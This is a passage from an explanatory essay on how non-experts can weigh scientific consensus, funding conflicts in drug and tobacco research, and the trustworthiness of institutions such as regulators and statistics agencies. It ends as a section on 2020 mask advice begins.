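The historian of science Naomi Oreskes favors diversity among scientists because she thinks that science earns trust through criticism inside a community, and that people with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same faults. One of her examples is Edward Clarke, a Harvard medical professor who argued in 1873 that hard study damaged women's ability to have children. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women doctors of the time, collected evidence from women and found that he was wrong. Clarke had many well-qualified male colleagues,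 but they shared his assumptions.

Climate science shows what a strong consensus looks like. About 97% of climate scientists accept that human activity is partly responsible for recent warming, according to Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*. They read the same journals and often use related computer models, so nobody should count them as thousands of independent witnesses. The lines of evidence are much more separate than the people:

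- Thermometers on land and instruments drifting in the oceans both record warming.
- Laboratory measurements show that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation.
- The mix of carbon isotopes in the air shows that the added carbon dioxide comes largely from fossil fuels.
- The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, which is what greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not.

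One shared error could hardly explain the thermometer readings, the isotopes in the air and the cooling of the stratosphere, because each is measured differently. A badly placed thermometer, for example, wouldn't change the isotope measurements.

Dissent from 3% of experts need not weaken the case for trusting the other 97% much. Dellsén argues that a consensus with some dissent can be better evidence than unanimity, because it suggests that the experts are making up their own minds. If everyone in a field agreed about everything, an outsider might reasonably wonder whether dissenters would be punished.

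### Measuring a consensus

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, the philosopher Peter Vickers says that people can treat a claim as established if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He maintains that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. That is hard to check, because nobody surveyed scientists in earlier centuries, but his standard is sensible, and it leaves out most new findings.

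To apply it, someone has to ask the scientists. In June 2023, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to one statement, that science has proved beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19 (*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, 2024). Each scientist received a short email from an academic at their own institution and chose one of five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The team got 6,807 replies. This response rate of 33.9% was the highest ever for a large global survey of scientists, according to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024). The team chose an uncontroversial statement to test the method and see what a consensus looks like when measured this way.

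Times Higher Education reported that Vickers hoped to poll as many as 100,000 scientists at a time. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in his network, now named C-SCOPE, between 2024 and 2027. In February 2024 he used the same method to survey astrobiologists. About 87% of those who replied thought that life probably exists beyond Earth, which falls short of his threshold. Even 99% would have been weak evidence, because nobody has found such life and the astrobiologists mostly rely on the same argument about the huge number of planets.

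Any survey of this kind has two problems. Two-thirds of the scientists contacted for the 2023 survey didn't reply, and they may think differently from those who did. If 97% of the people who reply accept a claim but only 90% of the others do, the true figure is about 92%, below the threshold. The survey also covered physicists, chemists and earth scientists, few of whom have studied viruses. Vickers and colleagues reply that a broad sample is harder to accuse of bias, and that scientists often judge claims by indirect evidence. But a physicist's answer about COVID-19 mostly shows whom she trusts. It provides some evidence about how reliable the virologists are but, like the neighbours' repetition of a forecast, adds almost no evidence about the virus itself. C-SCOPE's method can also record each field separately, and the figure for the relevant field matters most.

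### How people fake or misreport consensus

Petitions can make a small group look like a large share of scientists. The Global Warming Petition Project collected more than 31,000 American signatures against the mainstream view of climate change. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign, and millions of Americans have one, so the petition shows very little about what scientists think. The organisers counted only 39 climatologists among the signatories. According to IAI's *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Oreskes found that those who publicly reject the climate consensus haven't contributed to the peer-reviewed research. That is true of most people who sign petitions, but a few dissenters, such as the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen, have published a good deal.

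An official who wants an expert panel to reach a particular conclusion can choose members who already agree with it. In a field of 1,000 people where 3% dissent, the official could fill two panels of twelve from the 30 dissenters, and each panel's unanimity would reflect only how the official chose its members.

A professional association's statement can be accurate without showing what its members think. In 2007, the American Physical Society's council called the evidence for global warming "incontrovertible" without a vote of the whole membership. Finding out what physicists thought would have required a survey. The statement was still some evidence of their views, because council members who misrepresent their colleagues risk public objections. It would be stronger evidence if many associations in different countries had separately reached the same conclusion.

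News reports can also hide a real consensus. A television debate with one guest from each side makes a field that is split 97 to 3 look evenly divided, a mistake called *false balance*. Anderson wants reporters to state the facts first and to describe false claims as denials of those facts. Politicians can create a similar impression by pointing to the number of papers on their side. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, refused to let pregnant women with HIV have the drug AZT, citing "a huge volume of scientific literature" that called it dangerous. Such papers did exist, but the sociologist Harry Collins, whose account Time retells, says that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that by then they were old and very rare.

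### Where consensus is a poor guide

Time's paper warns journalists against relying too much on consensus. It draws on Vanessa Schipani, a philosopher and former fact-checker. She thinks that reporters have learned to avoid false balance, and that advice based on climate change and smoking doesn't suit most of the science that governments use. Politicians often have to act before the evidence is complete, when scientists usually still disagree. If people trusted only a consensus, they could hardly ever trust scientific advice when they needed it.

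She gives the example of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the evidence suggested that widespread masking would slow the virus, some suggested that it would do nothing, and a little suggested that it might make things worse. Some researchers wanted large randomised trials before drawing a conclusion, while others were satisfied with laboratory tests. They disagreed partly about values, such as how much evidence is enough to justify a small inconvenience. A reporter who looked for a consensus would have found none or exaggerated the agreement that existed.

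Schipani wants journalists to report whether scientists respond to new evidence and to the public's values, and to explain that disagreement is a normal part of research. She hopes this would make it harder to use disagreement to discredit science, but that is uncertain, because studies she cites suggest that stressing scientists' disagreements lowers public trust. Her criticism shows that a lack of consensus is no reason to ignore the evidence. But an existing consensus is just as informative as before, and a reader with no time to follow the research will still find it easier to check whether scientists agree than whether they are responsive.

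### Finding out whether agreement is independent

Time suggests that journalists ask how an agreement came about. He gives the example of a survey in which most virologists say that COVID-19 had a natural origin. Such a survey would mean much less if most of them had relied on a few leading researchers without examining the evidence. A novice can ask more specific questions:

1. **Who examined the evidence?** The owner of the cracked house can ask each surveyor whether he measured the crack or read somebody else's report.
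2. **Did they use different evidence?** Ten analyses of one set of measurements share its mistakes. A soil test and a year of readings from a gauge on the wall would not.
3. **Did anyone look for a mistake?** A surveyor who tried to prove a colleague wrong and failed adds more than one who merely approved the report.
4. **Could they have disagreed safely?** Agreement means little if dissenters lose their jobs, and more if some people do dissent and keep working.
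5. **Did any opponents change their minds?** Someone who expected the opposite result, or worked for a rival, is unlikely to have agreed out of loyalty.
6. **Who chose the people, and what exactly did they agree on?** Ten surveyors picked by the seller may not represent the profession. If they agreed only that the house is "not in immediate danger", they haven't said that the foundations are sound.

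## How interests and funding affect what experts say

A surveyor who also repairs foundations can earn £30,000 by telling the owner of a cracked house that its foundations are sinking. He has a conflict of interest, which is a stake in the answer that could distort what he finds, believes or says, though he may still be right.

Goldman thinks that if a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, she should trust the other more. This advice is often practical because experts' interests can be easier to discover than their track records. How much less to trust the biased expert depends on how the interest affects what that expert says.

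### From a motive to a misleading answer

An expert with a stake can lie or misreport the evidence. In 2001, researchers funded by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine reported that it helped depressed teenagers. Another team later reanalysed the raw data and found that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and could cause serious harm, including suicidal behaviour.

A sincere expert can be biased without knowing it. Goldman gives the example of an expert who regularly testifies for defendants in civil cases. Lawyers will keep hiring her only if she does well for them, and this may gradually affect how she reads the evidence.

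Sponsors can influence a result by choosing what to test and on whom. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) recounts a dispute about St John's wort, a herbal remedy. A 1996 review of trials found that it helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial in people with major depression, and the researchers concluded that the herb didn't work. Critics replied that even the herb's keenest supporters didn't expect it to help patients this seriously depressed, so both results may have been correct.

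A company can also mislead people by withholding results, even if everything it publishes is true. For example, it might run four trials and publish only the successful one.

People with a stake in an issue can also influence which experts the public hears from most by choosing whom to hire or fund, even if no expert changes his or her mind. A lawyer can interview five honest experts and hire the one who already agrees with her client. A company can fund scientists whose methods tend to produce results it likes.

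Experts also feel pressure to agree with their colleagues and employers. A researcher may keep quiet about a doubt that could cost her department its main grant, and governments can put similar pressure on their own agencies. Goldman is especially concerned about interests that a whole field shares, such as an interest in exaggerating the strength of its evidence to keep its funding. A novice who asks other experts in the field won't discover the exaggeration, because they share that interest.

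Since most of these distortions need no dishonest experts, even an excellent judge of character could be misled.

### What happens when companies pay for research

In 1999 Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published analyses of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Goldman reports that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Hartmann, Knoth and colleagues found a similar pattern in 150 cancer studies (*Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations*, 2003), though they note that Friedberg's team later moderated its conclusions.

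The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

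The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match the studies' results, so someone who reads only the conclusion may be reading the most distorted part. The reviewers had only four papers on side effects and couldn't tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

The reviewers also used standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly. Sponsored studies did as well as the others, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So a reader who looks only for sloppy methods will miss whatever makes sponsored results more favourable.

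### Whether companies simply fund better drugs

These figures could have an innocent explanation. A late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, so a company will try to test drugs that are likely to succeed. Its trials would then have better results even if everyone involved were impartial. Friedberg's comparison can't rule this out, and neither can most of the studies that Cochrane reviewed, because the sponsored and independent trials often tested different products.

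Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs that had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials Wyeth paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding.

She then applied the same idea to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug's reported advantage over the other treatments in the trial was 49% larger when its maker was involved. In trials that compared paroxetine with a placebo, for example, the drug's advantage was 16 percentage points when its maker was a sponsor and 2 points when it wasn't.

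Oostrom confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker rivals, but neither fact can explain why results differ between trials of the same pair of drugs. That difference remained when she accounted for a drug's age, which matters because a drug that does well in early trials by chance will tend to do worse in later ones.

Most of the difference seems to come from unpublished trials. She could find results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. She estimated that publishing every trial might remove about 90% of the sponsorship effect, assuming the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she did find. Differences in trial length, dose and patients explained almost none of the effect.

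Other careful comparisons have found smaller differences. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared trials of similar treatments in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Their preliminary result was that treatment effects, measured in odds, were about 10% more favourable in commercially funded trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, cites a review that found a 12% difference when there was a high risk that an industry funder had influenced the trial's design, conduct or analysis.

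In some fields, sponsorship may have little or no effect on results. Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, examined 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom tooth surgery and found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results. This doesn't rule out an effect, though. About 87% of the sponsored trials reported a significant result, compared with 78% of those that said they had no industry sponsor, and 42% of all the trials didn't say who had paid.

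Companies may be more cautious than academics when an error would cost them money. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that academic experiments on animals found larger benefits from these heart drugs than company-funded experiments did. This may be because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials has a strong interest in knowing how well a drug works. Even so, 18 of 19 company-funded studies had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the others.

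Oostrom's comparisons make it hard to believe that sponsorship has no effect on average, although nobody can tell whether a particular trial is biased just by seeing who paid for it. In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) uses a case study to argue that people should abandon the notion of funding bias altogether and not treat private money as a kind of original sin, but one case study can't outweigh those comparisons.

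### How much a sponsor's word is worth

A hypothetical example illustrates how this kind of bias affects testimony. Suppose half of all the drugs tested work. A company reports success for 98% of its drugs that work and 85% of those that don't, while an independent laboratory reports success for 80% of drugs that work and 20% of those that don't.

| | Company | Independent laboratory |
|---|---|---|
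| **Likelihood ratio of a reported success** | 98 ÷ 85, or about 1.15 | 80 ÷ 20, or 4 |
| **Chance that the drug works after a reported success** | 54% | 80% |
| **Likelihood ratio of a reported failure** | 15 ÷ 2, or 7.5 to 1 against the drug | 80 ÷ 20, or 4 to 1 against the drug |
| **Chance that the drug works after a reported failure** | 12% | 20% |

The company's praise hardly changes the probability that a drug works, because it praises nearly everything. But when it admits that a drug has failed, that is stronger evidence than the same report from the laboratory. Such admissions are rare. If the company tested 200 drugs, it would report only 17 failures, and 15 of those drugs wouldn't work.

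A company can be almost this uninformative without misreporting any trial. Suppose it runs four trials of each drug, each as accurate as the laboratory's, and publishes only the successes. A drug that works is almost certain to succeed at least once, but a drug that doesn't work also has a 59% chance of doing so by luck. Finding at least one published success therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. If a reader learned that one trial had succeeded and three had failed, the four results together would count 16 to 1 against the drug.

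Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. Oostrom found that the tendency of sponsored trials to favor the sponsor's drug shrank after this rule took effect, and that it was smaller in registered trials. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

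### Statements against interest and changes of side

The company's admission of failure is a *statement against interest*, meaning that the speaker stands to lose by making it. American courts normally refuse to hear what somebody said outside court, but by similar reasoning they may make an exception if the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

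An expert's change of side can be strong evidence for the same reason. Someone who has argued against a claim for years will find it embarrassing to accept it, so she is unlikely to do so unless the evidence is good. *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (Bennington, 2020) gives the example of Richard Muller, a physicist who had been sceptical about climate change but announced in 2012 that the warming was real and that humans were its main cause. The public would have learned almost nothing new from an environmental campaigner who said the same thing.

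Bennington thinks a conversion deserves extra weight only if it seems to come from evidence and there is no sign of bias. He discusses the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who has suggested that an object in the solar system may be an alien craft. Loeb risked his reputation by saying so, which might mean that he had good evidence. But the claim also brought him a lot of attention, so it is hard to say whether it was against his interests.

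Speakers know that converts are persuasive, and some exaggerate how strongly they used to disagree. In a field with thousands of members, a few people will also change their minds for poor reasons, and the side they join will publicize the change. A novice should check what the convert said before and whether other experts have been moving the same way.

### How tobacco companies sold doubt

Drug companies want doctors to feel sure that a product works, while the tobacco companies only needed smokers to doubt that cigarettes were killing them.

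By the end of 1953, studies of patients and experiments on mice had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The following month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. It said that nobody had proved the link and promised that the companies would pay for research into it.

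The committee that the tobacco companies set up gave grants to respectable scientists, many of whom studied other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity. Much of this work was sound, but it still helped the companies because it made the question of whether smoking causes cancer look open and provided experts who could truthfully say that cancer has many causes. Frederick Seitz, the physicist who later cast doubt on climate science, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds decide which medical research to fund.

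Tobacco companies' own people expressed less doubt in private than the companies did in public. In 1958, scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and reported that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Because these private admissions were against the industry's interest, they were much better evidence than its public statements. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson explained the industry's public strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

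Creating doubt about whether smoking causes lung cancer was easier for tobacco companies than convincing people that it doesn't would have been. They could say that more research was needed, which is nearly always true, without offering a rival theory that could survive criticism. Smokers who thought scientists were still arguing had a reason to put off quitting.

Tobacco companies would have said "not proven" whether or not cigarettes caused cancer, so their saying it had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it was almost no evidence either way. Somebody who hears this sort of doubt from an interested party should base her opinion on the other evidence. She can also ask what result would settle the question, since a scientist with a real doubt can usually describe one.

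### Ties that readers cannot see

Readers can discount an interested source only if they know about the interest. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

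Some researchers apparently don't think industry ties matter. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes papers whose authors disclosed industry funding but declared no competing interests.

A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. Ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. We would expect this pattern if companies were steering attention away from their products and towards their users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that they were. Scientists who study sharing may just need the companies' data more. The team also counted ties rather than mistakes, so the 49% isn't an estimate of how much of the research is wrong.

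### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Having something to gain from a claim does not make the claim false. Companies praise their good drugs as well as their bad ones. In the invented example, the company's praise had a likelihood ratio of 1.15, which is a reason to look for other evidence but not to think that the drug is useless.

Critics of an industry also have interests. Some sell books, some work for a competitor and some need to keep an audience angry. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compares reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Authors with ties to the food industry reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews, compared with 4 of 9 for authors without such ties. But all four unfavourable reviews by authors with ties had funding from industries that compete with sweeteners.

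Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor whose 1998 paper suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, had taken money from lawyers who were preparing to sue the vaccine's makers. He didn't tell the journal's readers. The payment was a good reason to check his work, but it didn't show that he was wrong. Researchers showed he was wrong by studying large numbers of children and finding no link.

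Bastian (2006), in *'They would say that, wouldn't they?'*, asks whether readers should watch for biases besides sponsorship. They should, because a surgeon who has performed an operation for 20 years will be reluctant to learn that it doesn't work, whoever pays for the trial.

A novice who ignored everyone with a stake would have few knowledgeable people left to ask. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with six or more articles on social media in these journals almost always had ties to the companies. Industry pays for an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and its trials are often bigger than others. In Rufato's sample, the median sponsored trial had 199 patients, compared with 60 for the median unsponsored trial. Similarly, a surveyor who repairs foundations has probably seen more sinking houses than one who only writes reports.

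Readers can judge experts' claims better by comparing experts whose interests conflict with one another. If the makers of Effexor and Prozac both say that a third company's drug works better than their own, that is a reason to believe them, because the claim goes against their financial interests.

### What to look up

Suppose a newspaper reports that a new pill prevents half of all migraines. A reader who knows no medicine can still find out who stands to gain from the claim.

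A reader can start by checking who paid for a study. A funding statement usually appears at the end of the paper. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, researchers should describe exactly what the funder did. A company that analysed the data had more opportunity to influence the result than one that only donated the pills. If the paper doesn't mention funding, the reader shouldn't assume the study was independent.

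Next, she can look at who chose the question and what they compared the pill with. Beating a placebo doesn't show that the pill is better than the migraine treatments people already take. A trial that gave the older treatment at too low a dose would show even less.

She can then look for the trial on a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov and check that the researchers registered it before the first patient joined. The register should also list the main result they planned to measure, which may differ from the one in the newspaper. Of the 70 wisdom tooth trials with a protocol that Rufato and colleagues could check, 27 had this or a similar discrepancy. She should also search for other trials of the same pill that finished years ago and never reported results.

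Finally, she can ask what each person in the article would lose by saying the opposite. The company's chief scientist might lose his job if he called the pill useless, so his praise is weak evidence that it works. Praise from a neurologist who gets no money from the company is stronger evidence, and a rival company's scientist admitting that the pill works is stronger still.

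## Judging whether a government body or other institution is trustworthy

A company usually needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new migraine pill. The regulator's staff can examine trial data that the company may never publish, so a patient may sensibly leave the checking to them. She still has to decide whether the regulator deserves her trust. An institution is harder to judge than an individual expert because hundreds of people may contribute to a single statement. But there is also more evidence to judge it by, including written rules, a long public record and, often, the findings of critics who have searched that record for mistakes.

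### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how much people rely on a source, while trustworthiness is how competent and honest the source is. People may trust a fraudster or ignore an excellent laboratory.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that public debate confuses trust with trustworthiness. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), she endorses Confucius's advice that a ruler should give up weapons, and then food, before giving up trust. But she thinks politicians who promise to "rebuild trust" have the wrong aim. "Nobody sensible simply wants more trust," she writes in *What we don't understand about trust* (O'Neill, 2013). Sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. They also trust people for particular tasks. She might trust a teacher to teach small children to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

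Surveys measure trust. Their recent results depend heavily on whom they ask about:

- In January 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 77% of Americans were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest. According to Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, the figure was 87% in April 2020.
- In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 87% of Americans were confident that their own doctor or nurse gave trustworthy information about public health. For the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, the figures were 59% to 61%, down from 72% to 74% two years earlier.
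- In a poll published in September 2026, AP-NORC (2026) found that 44% of Americans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies.
- The latest Wellcome Global Monitor compared 108 countries over time. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* reports that 77% of people had at least some trust in science in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025.

None of these figures shows whether scientists or agencies are reliable. In AP-NORC's polling, for example, the share of Republicans who trusted federal agencies' information rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. The agencies can't have become both more and less reliable overall. One party may have been reacting to a real change, but the poll can't show which party did.

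Trust also depends on people's circumstances. In the Wellcome survey, 39% of people who were living comfortably trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those who were struggling, although a measurement is equally accurate for both groups. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults in which trust in scientists depended less on judgments of their expertise than on whether scientists seemed to be "on the side of people like them". People can reasonably want that from someone who sets priorities, but a scientist who isn't on their side can still report accurate findings.

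Surveys remain useful to officials, who need to know whether people will act on a warning, but a reader deciding whether to believe the warning needs other evidence.

### What an outsider can check

Someone who can't judge an institution's work can still check whether the institution operates in ways that make false statements harder to produce, easier to catch or more damaging to whoever makes them.

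How leaders get and lose their jobs matters most when the truth is unwelcome to the person who appoints them. A fixed term that outlasts one government helps protect their independence, and so does a rule that they can be removed only for misconduct. A fixed term offers less protection without such a rule. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, has a four-year term, but the president can end it early.

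If a body publishes its methods and data, its critics can repeat the work. Few readers will do so, but they benefit because others can. The body should also announce changes of method in advance, since officials who have already seen the result could switch to a method that gives the one they want. But O'Neill, in *Trust and Transparency*, argues that openness can also create more ways to deceive the public. An agency might bury an awkward figure in thousands of pages, and officials who expect to see their emails in a newspaper may stop writing down their doubts.

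Recorded dissent shows how close a decision was. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, so outsiders can tell a 5–4 decision from a unanimous one. If a committee issues only a joint statement, outsiders can't tell whether the members agreed or a doubtful minority kept quiet.

A public list of corrections is usually a good sign. Any body that publishes thousands of figures will get some wrong, so one that never corrects anything is probably not looking for mistakes or not admitting them. Changing a web page without adding a date or an explanation is a bad sign. The Internet Archive often keeps the earlier version.

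An auditor is much more useful if the body it audits can't choose or dismiss it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration sets safety rules for aircraft, but a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s because a crash may be partly the fault of the people who wrote or enforced the rules.

The last thing to check is what the institution loses by being wrong. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill mentions a shop that lets her return socks without giving a reason. The offer is evidence that the socks are good, because bad ones would cost the shop money. A weather service takes a similar risk, because everyone can check its forecast the next day. A ministry that predicts what its policy will achieve thirty years from now risks almost nothing, because no one can check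 the prediction until then.

A body can have all these features and still be bad at its job, because the features make errors and lies easier to discover but don't make its staff competent.

### Regulatory capture and excessive caution

Some pressures on a regulator don't appear in its written rules. *Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result of regulation. A rule that adds a dollar to everyone's bill may be worth millions to a few companies, so the companies hire lobbyists while their customers hardly notice. Regulators also depend on companies for information, and some of their staff hope to work for those companies later.

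From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. It didn't allow any new company to join the major airlines in that time. Flights within California were outside its control, and in the 1970s they cost about half as much as flights of similar length between eastern states.

Capture can also happen gradually and without bribes. The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as safe. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

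Regulators can also be too cautious, because the public blames them more for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful. If an official approves a drug that kills people, their families will appear on television, but nobody knows which people died because she delayed a drug that would have saved them.

Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people. On average, approving it would cause 200 deaths and rejecting it would allow 900, so approval is better. But suppose the official deciding gets ten times as much blame for each death the drug causes as for each death it could have prevented. Approval then brings 2,000 units of expected blame and rejection only 900. An official who wants to avoid blame will reject the drug, even though approving it would save a net 700 lives on average.

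These two pressures require opposite corrections. If a very cautious regulator calls a drug safe, that is strong evidence, but its refusal to approve a drug is weak evidence of danger. The reverse is true of a captured regulator. The same agency may need both corrections on different questions. Critics have accused the FDA of being too lenient with the makers of opioid painkillers and too slow to approve heart drugs that European doctors were already using.

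### Testing official statistics

Official statistics are a good test of an institution because outsiders can sometimes measure the same thing in another way.

In 2007 Argentina's government took control of the national price index and replaced the official who ran it. The economist Alberto Cavallo then collected prices from supermarket websites in Argentina and four other Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. He found that inflation in Argentina averaged more than 20% a year, while the official rate was about 8%. At those rates, groceries that cost 100 pesos at the start would have cost about 131 pesos after three and a half years according to the official figures, and about 189 according to Cavallo's.

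Cavallo's online price figures broadly matched the official ones in the other countries, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, which is evidence that online prices weren't simply rising faster than prices in shops. Venezuela's government was also becoming authoritarian, so a reader who distrusted its price index for that reason would have been wrong about those years.

Argentina's government also gained by understating inflation, because it paid less on bonds linked to the index. In 2011 it began fining private economists who published their own estimates. Reliable official figures returned only after a new government took office at the end of 2015.

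Luis Martínez, another economist, tested growth figures from 184 countries by comparing them with night-time light recorded by satellites between 1992 and 2013. Places usually become brighter as their economies grow. Martínez found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported national income in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy with real growth of 3% would report about 4%.

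Martínez checked many economic differences that might make autocracies produce less light for each dollar of growth, and found that they didn't explain the gap. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Because light is a rough measure and his estimate is an average, his results give good reason to doubt autocracies' growth figures in general, but they can't show that a particular country's figure for a particular year is false.

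### The dismissal of the head of US labour statistics

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said that she had faked job figures before the 2024 election to help his opponent and that the new figures were "RIGGED". *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that his administration has never presented any evidence of manipulation.

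Trump's own examples weaken his case. He complained that BLS had overstated job growth by about 818,000 jobs in one case and 112,000 in another, but both figures came from BLS's own corrections. It published the larger one in August 2024 and the smaller one four days before the election, when lowering its job figures was unlikely to help the party in power. The commissioner also had little opportunity to change the figures. *Erika McEntarfer*, an encyclopedia article, explains that commissioners don't have access to the systems that collect the data, and that many people would notice if they altered the results.

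The estimates change for ordinary reasons. They come from a monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, some of which reply late (American Action Forum, *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*, 2026). Once a year, BLS also compares the survey with tax records that nearly all employers file with state authorities, and publishes the difference. BLS (2026) found that it had overcounted jobs in March 2025 by 861,000, or 0.5%. In the previous ten years the error had averaged 0.2% and never exceeded 0.3%. So Trump was right that BLS had made unusually large errors, but they weren't evidence of fraud. The preliminary estimate of the error for March 2026 was only 79,000 jobs, or 0.1% (BLS, *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, 2026).

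Since McEntarfer's dismissal, BLS has reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation, according to Mutikani (2026), writing for Reuters. On 7 August 2026 it also announced its largest downward revisions since those that led to the dismissal. All of these figures were unwelcome to the administration, so they are good evidence that BLS is still reporting what it finds. The 861,000 correction is weaker evidence, because it mostly concerned jobs that BLS had counted during Joe Biden's presidency.

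Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist, in August 2026. He promised in *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026) that career staff would approve any change of method and that BLS would announce it in advance. Outsiders can check whether he keeps that promise.

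The dismissal shows that a commissioner can lose her job after publishing an unwelcome number, even if nobody shows that it was wrong. Her successors now have more reason to hesitate before publishing one. This doesn't mean that the figures were false before August 2025 or have been false since, but a reader should now rely less on the commissioner's independence and more on checks that a commissioner can't easily control, such as tax records and private companies' payroll data.

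So far, the visible damage to the Bureau of Labor Statistics is to its competence, not its honesty. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and the administration had disbanded the outside boards that advised on its methods. A 43-day government shutdown also stopped the bureau from collecting the data for October 2025's unemployment rate, the first such gap.

Public trust has fallen too. SSRS (2026) found that 47% of Americans tended to trust federal statistics in March 2026, down from 53% in June 2025. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the dismissal reduced American output by about $20 billion because it made businesses and investors less certain about the economy. The estimate is rough because it compares newspaper articles from the weeks before and after the dismissal, when the weak job figures and new tariffs were also in the news. Erica Groshen, a co-author,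 is a former BLS commissioner and has an interest in showing that the bureau is valuable.

### Public advice about masks in 2020

An institution can mislead people because it has little evidence, is slow to correct a mistake, or shapes its statements to change people's behaviour. All three seem to have happened when American officials told the public not to buy masks in February 2020 and then recommended face coverings in April.

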